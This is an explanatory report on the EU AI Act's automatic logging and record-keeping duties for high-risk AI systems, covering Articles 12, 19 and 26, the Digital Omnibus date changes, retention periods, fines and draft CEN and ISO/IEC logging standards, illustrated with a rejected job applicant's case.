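# Automatic logging and record-keeping obligations for AI systems under law

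## What are AI logs, and why does the law require them?

An AI log is a record of events that an AI system writes automatically while it runs. Some laws require firms that build or use AI systems to make sure these logs exist and keep them for a time, so that people can later work out what a system did. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its logging duties apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and from 2 August 2028 for others.

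Suppose an employer in 2028 receives several hundred applications for one post and uses software to sort them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. The software extracts the facts from each CV, turns them into numbers that it can compare with the job description, scores the candidates and ranks them into a shortlist for a recruiter, who makes the final choice. One applicant, whose CV ranked too low for the recruiter to open, suspects discrimination and complains. The recruiter never saw the CV and cannot explain the ranking. Scoring it again proves little, because an update to the underlying language model may have changed the scores since then, a risk the paper also lists. The only evidence of what the software did is its log, if it kept one. The log would contain the text taken from the CV, the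 score, the rank and the version of the model.

EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reproduction of the consolidated text, lists the applicant's right to complain to a regulator (Article 85) and right to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems, which include hiring software (Article 86). The employer must provide that explanation, and without a log it would have little information to base it on.

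### The terms the law uses

The software company in this example is the provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page defines as whoever develops an AI system, or commissions one, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, defined there as whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An employer that builds its own screening tool is both. The system's intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The amount of traceability that the Act requires depends on the provider's own description of that purpose.

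The logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, the most strictly regulated of those the Act permits. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, including biometric identification, education, migration management and recruitment. Recruitment covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws, or is itself such a product, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment (a check that the product meets the legal requirements). Some systems with an Annex III use are excluded from the high-risk category because the provider has assessed and documented that they pose no significant risk of harm.

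The applicant would complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. For most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task), the European Commission's AI Office supervises the provider instead. The employer would still answer to the national authority.

The Act does not define "event" or "traceability". Working definitions come from the draft logging standard in *AI trustworthiness framework*, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) released for comment in May 2026 and may still change. The draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances over time. A score, an error message, the arrival of a CV and a recruiter's decision to override the ranking are all events. A note extends the term to expected changes that fail to occur, so a human review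 that should have happened but didn't would also count.

In general, traceability is the ability to trace a system and its history, from specification to retirement. For the Act's logging article, the draft defines it more narrowly as the ability to reconstruct, from the automatic logs, enough of how the system was working for an authority or the provider to check that the running system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could be good enough for both checks and still leave the applicant unable to tell why one candidate scored 41 and another 78.

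### Logs, technical documentation and incident reports

Discussions of "AI records" often conflate three things that the Act treats separately. One is the logs, which software writes during use and which concern particular runs of the system. Another is the technical documentation, which the provider's staff write before the system goes on sale and keep up to date afterwards. It describes the system in general: its capabilities and limits, its algorithms and data, how the provider trained and tested it, and how the provider manages its risks. In the hiring case, the documentation would explain how the tool scores a CV and how well it did in tests, but it would not mention the applicant.

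People also write incident reports, but they do so after something has gone badly wrong. The provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities about serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers that the AI Office supervises report to that office, which passes the information on to the national authority. One applicant's complaint would not normally lead to a report, though evidence that the tool had marked down a whole ethnic group might.

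A provider can therefore have faultless documentation and no usable logs, or the reverse. But the technical documentation includes the provider's plan for monitoring the system after sale, and the logs supply data for carrying out that plan. A provider without logs would also have to write incident reports largely from memory. The 2024 Act let small and medium-sized firms simplify their technical documentation, and a 2026 amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", the next size up, but none of these firms gets similar relief for logs.

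### How the duty came about

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act included an article on logging. By November 2022, the article was close to its final wording in the Council's draft. BSI's *AI system logging*, a proposal for a technical standard on the British Standards Institution's website, quotes that draft. The draft article already included the automatic recording of events over the system's life cycle and the same purposes as the final Act. Its list of what logs must contain at minimum for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces) matches the final list point for point.

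The same proposal records a discussion of what the logs were for. Its drafter thought that some cases might call for real-time logging, with the output sent directly to the bodies that check the system. Commission observers at a meeting in Brussels thought that real-time transmission might be unnecessary, depending on the situation, and that a "blackbox" approach could be enough, in which the system stores the data and someone retrieves it when needed. The Act's logging article likewise doesn't require a system to send its logs to anyone, so until a regulator asks for them, the logs stay with the firms whose conduct they may be used to question.

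According to europeansources.info, the Council adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and both institutions had approved it by 21 May 2024. The Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

The legislators gave their reason in *Recital 71*, which is on the European Commission's website. (A recital is a passage in a law's preamble that explains the law but is not legally binding.) They argued that comprehensible information on how high-risk systems are developed and how they perform throughout their lifetime is essential for tracing the systems, verifying compliance and monitoring them after sale. Most of the recital deals with technical documentation. Only the last sentence is about logs, and it restates the duty without arguing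 for it.

The case for logs must therefore rest on the recital's words about performance over a system's lifetime. That case is sound as far as it goes, because a log can show how a system behaved in its third year of use, which a file the provider wrote before sale cannot. But the legislators did not specify in the recital how detailed a log should be or whose questions it should help answer, and they left much of that to technical standards.

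### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The Act's high-risk rules, including those on logging, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. Providers were supposed to have harmonised standards by then, but the standards came late. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance once the Official Journal cites it. Without one, each provider has to decide what level of traceability is appropriate and defend that choice.

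European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, traces the delay in the standards for high-risk AI systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and the extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

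In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement in a wider package of amendments. This led to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. European Parliament Research dates its adoption to 29 May 2026, but the regulation lists the Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signing on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

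Missing standards were the best-known reason for the delay. In recital 40 of the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the legislators also blamed late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, and judged that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. CEN plans to publish its logging standard on 30 May 2027. If publication slips by more than about six months, the logging duty will apply to Annex III systems before the standard is available.

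| Systems | Original rule | Rule since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | Duties apply from 2 August 2026 | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | Duties apply from 2 August 2027 | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market, with no significant design change | Exempt if on the market before 2 August 2026 | Exempt if on the market before 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
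| Systems already on the market and meant for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved the dates for these duties without changing their text. None of its 43 numbered points amending the AI Act changes Article 12 (what a system must be able to record), Article 19 (the provider's duty to keep logs) or Article 26 (the deployer's duties). The Omnibus does add Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

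The Omnibus changes which products the duties apply to. It narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists the user or improves a product's efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety, so fewer systems will be high-risk under the Annex I route. A new Article 2(13) also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for Annex I systems because a product law already protects people at least as well. Those ranges include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so a provider of medical AI, for example, could end up logging under the rules for medical devices.

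The Omnibus removes AI in machinery from the direct scope of the logging articles and has the Commission write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect Articles 12 and 19, among others, but again not Article 26. It is unclear from the Omnibus alone what would oblige a factory that uses such a machine to keep the machine's logs.

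### Systems already on the market

The postponement also widens the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2). Operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date come under the Act only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. The cut-off used to be 2 August 2026, the date that DATUREX's *Art. 111 AI Act* still gives. The Omnibus replaced it with "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". The new wording is untidy because Article 113 gives one date for Annex III systems and another for Annex I systems. The commentary in rgpd.com's *Article 111* treats this as two matching cut-offs, which seems the natural reading. On that reading, the exemption also covers Annex III systems put on the market in the sixteen months after the old cut-off, and Annex I systems put on the market in the two years after it.

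Under recital 39, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, because it depends on when the first unit lawfully reached the EU market. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell it to new employers in 2031 without logging, as long as the design stays the same.

The weak point is how long a design stays the same. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change after release that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A vendor that replaced the language model inside its hiring tool would struggle to argue that nothing significant had changed. Routine updates are harder to classify. The rule gives vendors some reason to leave old systems unchanged.

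Article 111(2) exempts the operators of an unchanged older system from the whole Act, apart from the ban on certain practices in Article 5. Read literally, this exemption would seem to deprive the rejected applicant of the right to an explanation as well as the log.

Public authorities get no such permanent exemption. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for their use must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The Omnibus kept that date but moved the others, which cut the extra time for older Annex III systems used by public authorities from four years to two years and eight months. A screening tool unchanged since 2027 would need logs by August 2030 if it was meant for a ministry, but might never need them if it was meant for a bank. AI components of the EU's own large IT systems for borders, visas and policing, which Annex X lists, have until 31 December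 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

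## What does the EU AI Act require to be recorded, and for how long?

Article 12 of the Act covers the logging that providers build into their systems, Article 13 covers what they tell deployers about it, Articles 19 and 26 cover how long providers and deployers keep the logs, and Article 99 covers fines. Most of the difficulty comes from two phrases the Act does not define, one about who controls a log and the other about how long it is appropriate to keep it.

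### What a system must be able to record

Article 12(1), in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. This is a design requirement, so a vendor breaches it by selling a hiring tool with no logging function, even before anyone uses the tool.

The Act is less clear about what happens when the tool can log but the employer has switched logging off. The retention rules cover only logs that the system has generated, and with logging off there are none. The employer would more likely breach Article 26(1), which requires it to follow the provider's instructions, but only if those instructions say to leave logging on. The provider could avoid the problem by making logging impossible to switch off, but Article 12 doesn't expressly require that.

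The word "lifetime" refers to how long the system must be able to log, not how long the logs are kept. The vendor Flux Point Studios interprets this in its guide as lasting until the system is decommissioned, whatever happens to supplier contracts or databases, which seems right. A tool in its twelfth year of use must still be able to log, though the entries from its first year may already have been deleted.

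Under Article 12(2), the provider must make the system able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree appropriate to its intended purpose.

"Risk" here means risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In hiring, the obvious risk is discrimination, which a single rejection rarely reveals. Punzi and colleagues, whose paper includes a toolkit of 488 questions for builders of hiring tools, ask which outputs or patterns a provider treats as warning signs. Their examples are the systematic rejection of candidates from certain linguistic backgrounds and unexpected shifts in the distribution of rankings. A provider can't see either pattern in a log of errors alone. It needs the ordinary cases too, so the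 paper suggests logging inputs, outputs and metadata, and setting automatic alerts for when a fairness measure crosses a threshold. One such measure is demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that the tool selects.

To compare groups, the provider has to know who belongs to each one, which can require handling sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the European Union added in the Digital Omnibus, lets providers and deployers use such data to detect bias if they meet strict conditions. Among other things, they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

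Substantial modifications call for a different kind of log entry. A hiring tool built on another company's language model can start behaving differently even if its vendor changes nothing. If the log records the model version with each score, the vendor can trace a drop in scores in March to a model change that month instead of guessing at the cause.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. Some of this data may come from deployers. The Commission was going to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first logging duties apply. Providers unsure what to log may get more practical help from that template than from Article 12.

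The purposes in Article 12(2) do not include supporting the right to an explanation in Article 86. An employer will often be able to answer an applicant from entries that the tool made for other reasons. But if an event matters only for explaining one decision, such as a particular line of a CV changing the score, a vendor could argue that Article 12 doesn't require the tool to record it.

### The fixed list for remote biometric identification

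Article 12(3) contains the only fixed list of log contents in the Act. It applies to remote biometric identification systems, which check faces or other bodily features against a database. Their logs must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

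The entry on verification refers to Article 14(5), which normally requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it.

Suppose police run live face recognition at a railway station from 09:00 to 17:00. The cameras scan 40,000 faces and the system reports three matches. The minimum log would hold the start and end times, the watchlist, the three matching images and the names of the officers who checked them. It need not hold the other 39,997 faces. This protects the privacy of many passers-by, but it also means nobody could use the log to check whether the system had missed someone on the watchlist. The minimum log also need not include how close each match was, which software version was running or what the officers decided. A provider may still have to log some of these details, because Article 12(2) requires an appropriate level of traceability.

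Some compliance material, such as the unfinished draft *Record-Keeping* from the company Bauer Group, presents the four items as minimum requirements for all high-risk AI. This would be a poor guide for a hiring tool, which has no watchlist or biometric matches. A vendor could meet all four requirements without recording a single score. The draft also changes the item on input data from data that led to a match to data that led to a search, which at the railway station would mean keeping all 40,000 faces.

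### What the deployer must be told and must watch for

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, the mechanisms that let deployers properly collect, store and interpret the logs. The wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the whole Act with the changes marked. Helping deployers interpret the logs is the most demanding part of this duty. For example, a recruiter can't use an entry of 0.41 without knowing whether it is a similarity score, a probability or a position in a ranking. The explanation is only for deployers, so an applicant or a regulator has no claim to one under this article. A vendor that stores all the logs itself could also use the words "where relevant" to argue that the employer has nothing to collect.

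Article 26(5), which the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives in full, requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If an employer has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when recruiters use it as instructed, it must inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Police and other law enforcement bodies don't have to pass on sensitive operational data.

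Article 26(5) doesn't specify how often a deployer must look at the logs, so the quality of the monitoring depends a good deal on the vendor's instructions. If they require a monthly comparison of rejection rates, the employer has to make one. If they require attention only to error messages, an employer could follow them for years while the tool marked down older applicants.

### Who counts as controlling a log

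Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that the system automatically generates, "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers in nearly the same words. The control condition and the six-month period apply to both, although Bauer Group's draft mentions control only for providers and six months only for deployers.

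How much this phrase limits the duty depends on where the software runs. If an employer installs a hiring tool on its own servers and the vendor has no access, the employer controls the logs and the vendor has no logs to keep. If the vendor runs the tool as an online service, the vendor clearly controls the logs, but it is harder to tell whether the employer does too.

On a narrow reading, "control" covers only logs in the employer's own storage, so an employer that only views a dashboard would have none to keep. On a wider reading, it also covers logs the employer is entitled to obtain, for instance through an export button or a contract term. The wider reading better suits the rule's aim, since an employer could otherwise escape Article 26(6) by choosing a hosted tool and never downloading its logs. However, the legislators wrote "control" rather than "access", and the words "to the extent"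 suggest that they expected some employers to hold few or no logs. The Commission's guidelines on Article 26 could settle the point. Until then, a careful employer would have its contract state which logs the vendor keeps, for how long, and how quickly the vendor must provide a copy.

A third company may hold some of the most useful records. If a hiring tool sends each CV to a language model run by another firm, that firm may store the request and the reply. It is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring tool, so Articles 19 and 26 don't require it to keep anything. The closest provision is Article 25(4), which requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. They could include logs in that agreement. The Omnibus added breaches of Article 25(4) to the list of offences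 that carry a fine.

Firms may also lose track of logs that they clearly control. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, most mid-market companies have retention policies. But they often lack proof that the policies cover their particular AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### How long is long enough

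Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. A regulator could find that a particular system needed longer. Questions about a tool that decides who gets a job interview arise on a different timescale from questions about one that sorts luggage photographs for an airline. But the Act doesn't list periods for different kinds of system, and the provider defines the intended purpose in its own documents, so each firm has to choose a period and be ready to defend it.

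Both articles allow other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, to change the minimum period. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide for engineers takes this to mean that a deployer subject to two periods must keep the logs for the longer one. That is right if the other law also sets a minimum, but not if it requires deletion, because "provided otherwise" can mean a shorter period as well as a longer one.

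Under Article 26, for example, police generally need authorisation to use face recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect. It must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. The police must request it in advance or without undue delay, and within 48 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. Article 12(3) requires the log to include any matching face image, so the police would have to delete that part of the log even if it was only two days old. They would still keep the separate note that Article 26(10) requires in the police file.

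General data protection rules require firms to delete personal data they no longer need, but a firm with a legal duty to keep a log for six months needs it for that long. The two sets of rules conflict more after those six months. An employer that keeps applicants' logs for three years to be safe under the AI Act must be able to explain why it needs them that long for hiring, or it risks a complaint under data protection law.

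Financial institutions whose internal governance is regulated by EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires. As deployers, they also meet the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) by complying with that law's governance rules. The sentences on financial institutions don't repeat the six-month minimum, so it is not entirely clear whether the period in financial law replaces it or applies alongside it. A bank that keeps its logs for the longer of the two periods would be safe on either reading, unless another law required deletion.

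The rule depends on the type of firm, not on what the AI does, so the logs from a bank's hiring tool belong with its financial records even though hiring is not a financial service. This case is realistic, since Punzi and colleagues developed their toolkit with a partner bank and describe a supply chain in which a bank provides the hiring tool and a human resources department uses it.

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the EU declaration of conformity available to the authorities until ten years after the system went on the market or into service, which is twenty times the minimum for logs. Some gap is sensible, because a provider has one set of documentation for a system and it need contain little about individuals, whereas logs grow with every use and may be full of personal data. But a regulator who investigates in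 the third year may find no record of how the system worked in its first two years, even though the description of how it was supposed to work must still be available.

### An applicant rejected on 10 January 2028

Suppose a vendor first puts a hiring tool on the EU market on 15 December 2027. That is after the start date for Annex III systems, so the exemption for older systems doesn't apply. The tool runs on the vendor's servers and sends each CV to a language model run by another company. A component on the employer's network records when recruiters open a shortlist and whether they change it. On 10 January 2028, the tool ranks an applicant too low for the shortlist, and the employer sends a rejection the same day.

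| Record | Who holds it | First day the AI Act may allow deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Text taken from the CV, score, rank and model version | Vendor | 11 July 2028 |
| Recruiters' views of the shortlist and any overrides | Employer | 11 July 2028 |
| Request to the language model and its reply | Model company | No minimum in Articles 19 or 26; depends on the contract |
| Technical documentation | Vendor | 16 December 2037 |

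The July dates depend on the assumptions that the six months start when the system writes the entry and that six months is long enough for a hiring tool. Neither article gives a starting point, but counting from the entry is the natural reading, and any other would make the period depend on when somebody closed a file or stopped using the tool.

The applicant should at least have known about the software, because Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The applicant nevertheless waits, and complains to the market surveillance authority on 10 October 2028 after hearing that a friend with a similar background had the same experience. The complaint is not too late, because Article 85, as Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces it, sets no deadline and lets anyone complain who has grounds to think that someone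 has infringed the Act. But the vendor and the employer could both have deleted their logs of the decision three months earlier.

The authority would still have the technical documentation and more recent logs. On 10 October, the two firms must still hold entries going back to about 10 April. If the tool was still running the same model in April, the authority could check these entries for signs that it ranked people from the applicant's background lower than others. The applicant's own score, rank and extracted CV would probably be lost, along with any chance of showing that the tool had, for example, misread a date and recorded ten years of experience as one.

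The employer's explanation under Article 86 could then cover the tool's general role and the criteria for the job, but little about this applicant.

The applicant might argue that deleting the logs in July was itself a breach, because six months is too short for a tool whose mistakes people discover slowly. One purpose of logging is to find risks to fundamental rights, which supports this argument because complaints can reveal such risks. The employer could reply that the legislators set the six-month minimum in the same law that lists recruitment in Annex III, and that Article 12(2) does not include handling individual complaints among the purposes of logging. The text favors the employer, but the word "appropriate" must add something to the minimum, and recruitment looks like one of the better cases for a longer period.

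An earlier complaint would have helped, but not automatically, because neither Article 19 nor Article 26 pauses the retention period when someone complains. The employer must cooperate with any action the authorities take, and deleting a log that an authority had just asked about would be hard to call cooperation. The AI Office has a clearer power under Article 75a(6), which the Omnibus added, to order a firm to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. But this power covers only the systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a hiring tool whose vendor also developed the underlying model. In this example the model comes from an unrelated company, so the power would not normally be available.

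### What a breach can cost

The maximum fine for breaking the logging rules is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. Article 99(4), as given in *Article 99*, lists the deployer's duties in Article 26 directly. It covers Articles 12, 13 and 19 only indirectly, by listing Article 16, which sums up the provider's duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that Article 16(e) includes keeping the logs "when under their control". Article 16 also requires providers to make sure that their systems meet the design requirements, which include Articles 12 and 13.

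The 7% ceiling on fines, with its alternative of €35 million, applies to the practices that Article 5 bans outright, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* page makes clear, although the figure is still cited in connection with logging. A company that used a banned system and kept no logs could face this ceiling for using the system, but not for the missing logs.

For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could previously have been fined up to €15 million for failing to keep logs, but the maximum is now €3 million. Member states write the detailed penalty rules, which may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

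Giving an authority false information is a separate offence with a lower maximum fine, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover according to EdLaw. A large company therefore risks a smaller fine for answering a request with misleading logs (up to 1% of turnover) than for deleting its logs too early (up to 3%). The difference may matter little in practice, because a company that replaces its logs with edited ones has arguably also failed to keep the originals.

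Where the AI Office is the supervisor, it can fine a firm at the 3% level for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, including those that Article 99(4) leaves out. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to make a firm comply with, for example, an order to produce information. It has five years to act from the date of the infringement or, if the infringement is ongoing, from the day it ends. The minimum retention period for the relevant logs could expire four and a half years before that deadline.

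### Which systems must log, and what the text leaves out

Article 12 requires logging only for high-risk AI systems. It doesn't cover a shop's customer service chatbot or a program that suggests film titles, unless some other feature makes them high-risk. The same test applies to AI agents. Article 2 excludes from the whole Act systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and testing before release, except in real-world conditions. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the original text, contains the full list. Being open-source does not exempt a high-risk system, so a developer who puts a free, open-source hiring tool on the market has the same duty to build in logging as a commercial vendor.

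The artificialintelligenceact.eu page for *Article 19* still lists 2 August 2026 as the start of the provider's duty to keep logs, but the Omnibus has since moved that date.

Article 12 does not expressly require tamper-evident logs, meaning logs built so that anyone checking them later can detect a change. Its three paragraphs do not mention digital signatures, cryptographic hashes, write-once storage or any other protection against editing. Articles 19 and 26 require firms to keep the logs but do not specify how to protect them. None of these articles expressly forbids an employer from keeping its hiring logs in an ordinary spreadsheet that any manager can edit. Some protection is arguably implied, because Article 12(2) requires an appropriate level of traceability, and nobody can reliably trace what a system did from a record that its owner could have rewritten. That argument has some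 force for a system that helps police to identify suspects. But it depends on what "appropriate" means in a particular case, and a vendor who claims that Article 12 expressly requires signed logs is going beyond the text.

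## What would the draft technical standards have a system log?

Article 12 sets out the purposes logs must serve, but not which entries a system should record. European standards bodies are drafting a standard to turn those purposes into requirements that engineers can build and test against. The standard will be voluntary, but firms that follow it will benefit from the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, as European Parliament Research explains.

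This presumption mostly affects who has to prove what. Suppose an authority objects that a hiring tool doesn't log which version of its language model produced each score. Without a harmonised standard, the vendor must argue from the general wording of Article 12 that its logs are good enough. With one, the vendor can show that it followed the relevant clause, and the authority must then show that the logs still fall short of the Act. The presumption covers only requirements that the standard covers, so Annex ZA of CEN's draft matches the draft's clauses to those of the Act.

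Until the Official Journal cites the standard, firms have to find their own sources. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's duties for high-risk systems into eleven groups, including record-keeping, and attaches practical checks to each. Many of the checks come from existing standards, audit manuals and research papers. One, from a manual by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, is whether the system records its actions in tamper-evident logs. Article 12 doesn't expressly require that. A firm that started from a different manual might settle on a weaker check, and no firm could be sure that a regulator would accept either one.

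### Two documents, one built on the other

Two draft standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 24970, is an international draft that covers logging in AI systems generally, wherever firms sell them. The European draft, CEN's prEN 18229-1, covers what Article 12 requires. It lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of the international text becomes a requirement of the European one.

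*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this division of labour to the 1991 Vienna Agreement, which keeps ISO and CEN from developing the same standard in parallel. ISO leads where technical experts already agree on a problem, and CEN works alongside or adds what European law requires. The ISO/IEC draft has no annex matching its clauses to the Act. A vendor that followed only that draft would have a sound engineering basis for its logs, but probably no presumption of conformity.

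CEN's draft also relies on separate standards for quality management and risk management. A vendor needs the risk management standard to work out which dangers its logs should help investigate, and that standard is also late.

The full drafts are not free, and CEN's costs from €90.50 at DIN, the German standards body. The wording discussed here comes from public samples of CEN's May 2026 draft and ISO/IEC's November 2025 draft, which contain the opening clauses and contents lists. *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), by the German technical association VDE, is a public summary of the later clauses of ISO/IEC 24970. Any of these details could change before the standards are published.

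### How much traceability a system needs

Under CEN's draft, a log records events according to criteria set in advance. Its examples include a new sensor reading, a fall in prediction accuracy, a change in security status and a change in the use of resources such as processor time. A note adds that events can form causal chains. In a hiring tool, for example, a new model version might lower some candidates' scores, which might lead recruiters to override the ranking more often. A vendor that logged only the overrides would see that recruiters disagreed with the tool but not what had changed.

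How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could do. The provider must list the "hazardous situations" it has identified, meaning circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a possible source of harm. It then applies the questions from a table of "traceability levels" to that list, and some answers add requirements.

The first question in the table is whether any of the harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep logs "until the harm can be identified and attributed". That period is much more specific than the Act's "appropriate" one.

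The vendor's answer to that question would matter a great deal to the applicant rejected on 10 January 2028. An employer can compensate a rejected candidate or consider them for another post, but it has usually given the original job to somebody else. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even when the person affected is unaware of it, so discrimination would count as harm from the day of the rejection, nine months before the applicant complained. If that harm is irreversible, deleting the logs in July looks premature.

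The longer period seems the better reading for hiring. The vendor could argue that "can be identified" refers to the moment when its own monitoring could have found the problem, and that a monthly comparison of rejection rates could find it within weeks. But such a comparison finds a pattern across many candidates, and may not be enough to attribute harm to one person's rejection. Even on the longer reading, the wording gives no final date, and data protection law would still limit how long a firm could hold the CVs.

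It is also unclear how much a retention rule in this standard would help a vendor legally. The duty to keep logs is in Article 19, not Article 12, so the presumption of conformity would cover that duty only if Annex ZA lists it.

### Which events belong in the log

CEN's contents list sorts the events to log by the purposes in Article 12 and includes a summary table. Two groups support the analysis of hazardous situations. The others cover signs of a possible substantial modification, events for the provider's monitoring after sale, and events for the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. In a hiring tool, a change of language model would belong with the possible modifications, while a rising number of overrides would be useful to both the vendor and the employer. One entry can serve several purposes, so a vendor wouldn't need a separate log for each group.

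The draft has further clauses for remote biometric identification, which follow the fixed list in Article 12(3). That list requires the log to record the start and end of each "use" but doesn't define a use. CEN's clauses help by defining operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. If police at the railway station switched the system off for half an hour at noon, the log should therefore show two uses that day.

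CEN's groups are about why an event matters. ISO/IEC's draft sorts events by what sets off the entry, and names three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What the draft lists | Example in a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, transmission of user information | A recruiter asks for a shortlist and the tool returns one |
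| Automated monitoring | Deliberately misleading inputs, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, model drift, records of model development for audits | The share of older applicants selected falls below a set threshold |
| Human oversight | Interventions by users or operators | A recruiter moves a candidate onto the shortlist |

User requests and their outcomes are the most useful of these for an individual applicant, because an ordinary rejection doesn't trigger an automated alert. The automated triggers work only if the vendor has built the monitoring they depend on. A tool with no bias monitor will never log a bias alert, and an employer could easily take the absence of alerts as a sign that the tool is unbiased.

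Logging errors has the same weakness. ISO/IEC defines an error as a gap between a computed value and the true or correct one, so a tool that reads ten years of experience as one has made an error. But the tool can't detect this error, so it would log the wrong figure as a normal result. VDE's summary of what logs must capture is mostly about errors that software can detect: the error code, the severity, the failed operation, the number of retries and how the system recovered. These details are more useful to an engineer after a crash than to someone who suspects that a tool running normally has treated them unfairly.

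The draft names communication between a system and its components as one possible source of log data. The outside company that runs the hiring tool's language model has no duty to keep logs, but the tool's vendor could partly make up for this by having the tool record the requests it sends to the model and the replies it receives.

### A sample log entry

According to ISO/IEC's draft, a log entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself (the "payload") and a severity level. The draft largely leaves the contents of the payload to the system's designers. The entry for the rejected applicant might look like this, with invented values.

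| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2028-01-10T09:14:07.318+01:00 | Places the ranking in time, including the time zone |
| Source identifier | Ranking component, release 3.4 | Shows which part of the tool wrote the entry |
| Event code | Inference | Marks the entry as an output, not an error or an override |
| Severity | Routine | Lets staff filter entries |
| Payload: application number | A-20417 | Identifies the application without the applicant's name |
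| Payload: job description | Version 2 | Shows what the tool compared the CV with |
| Payload: extracted facts | Experience: 1 year; degree: yes; languages: 3 | Records what the tool took from the CV |
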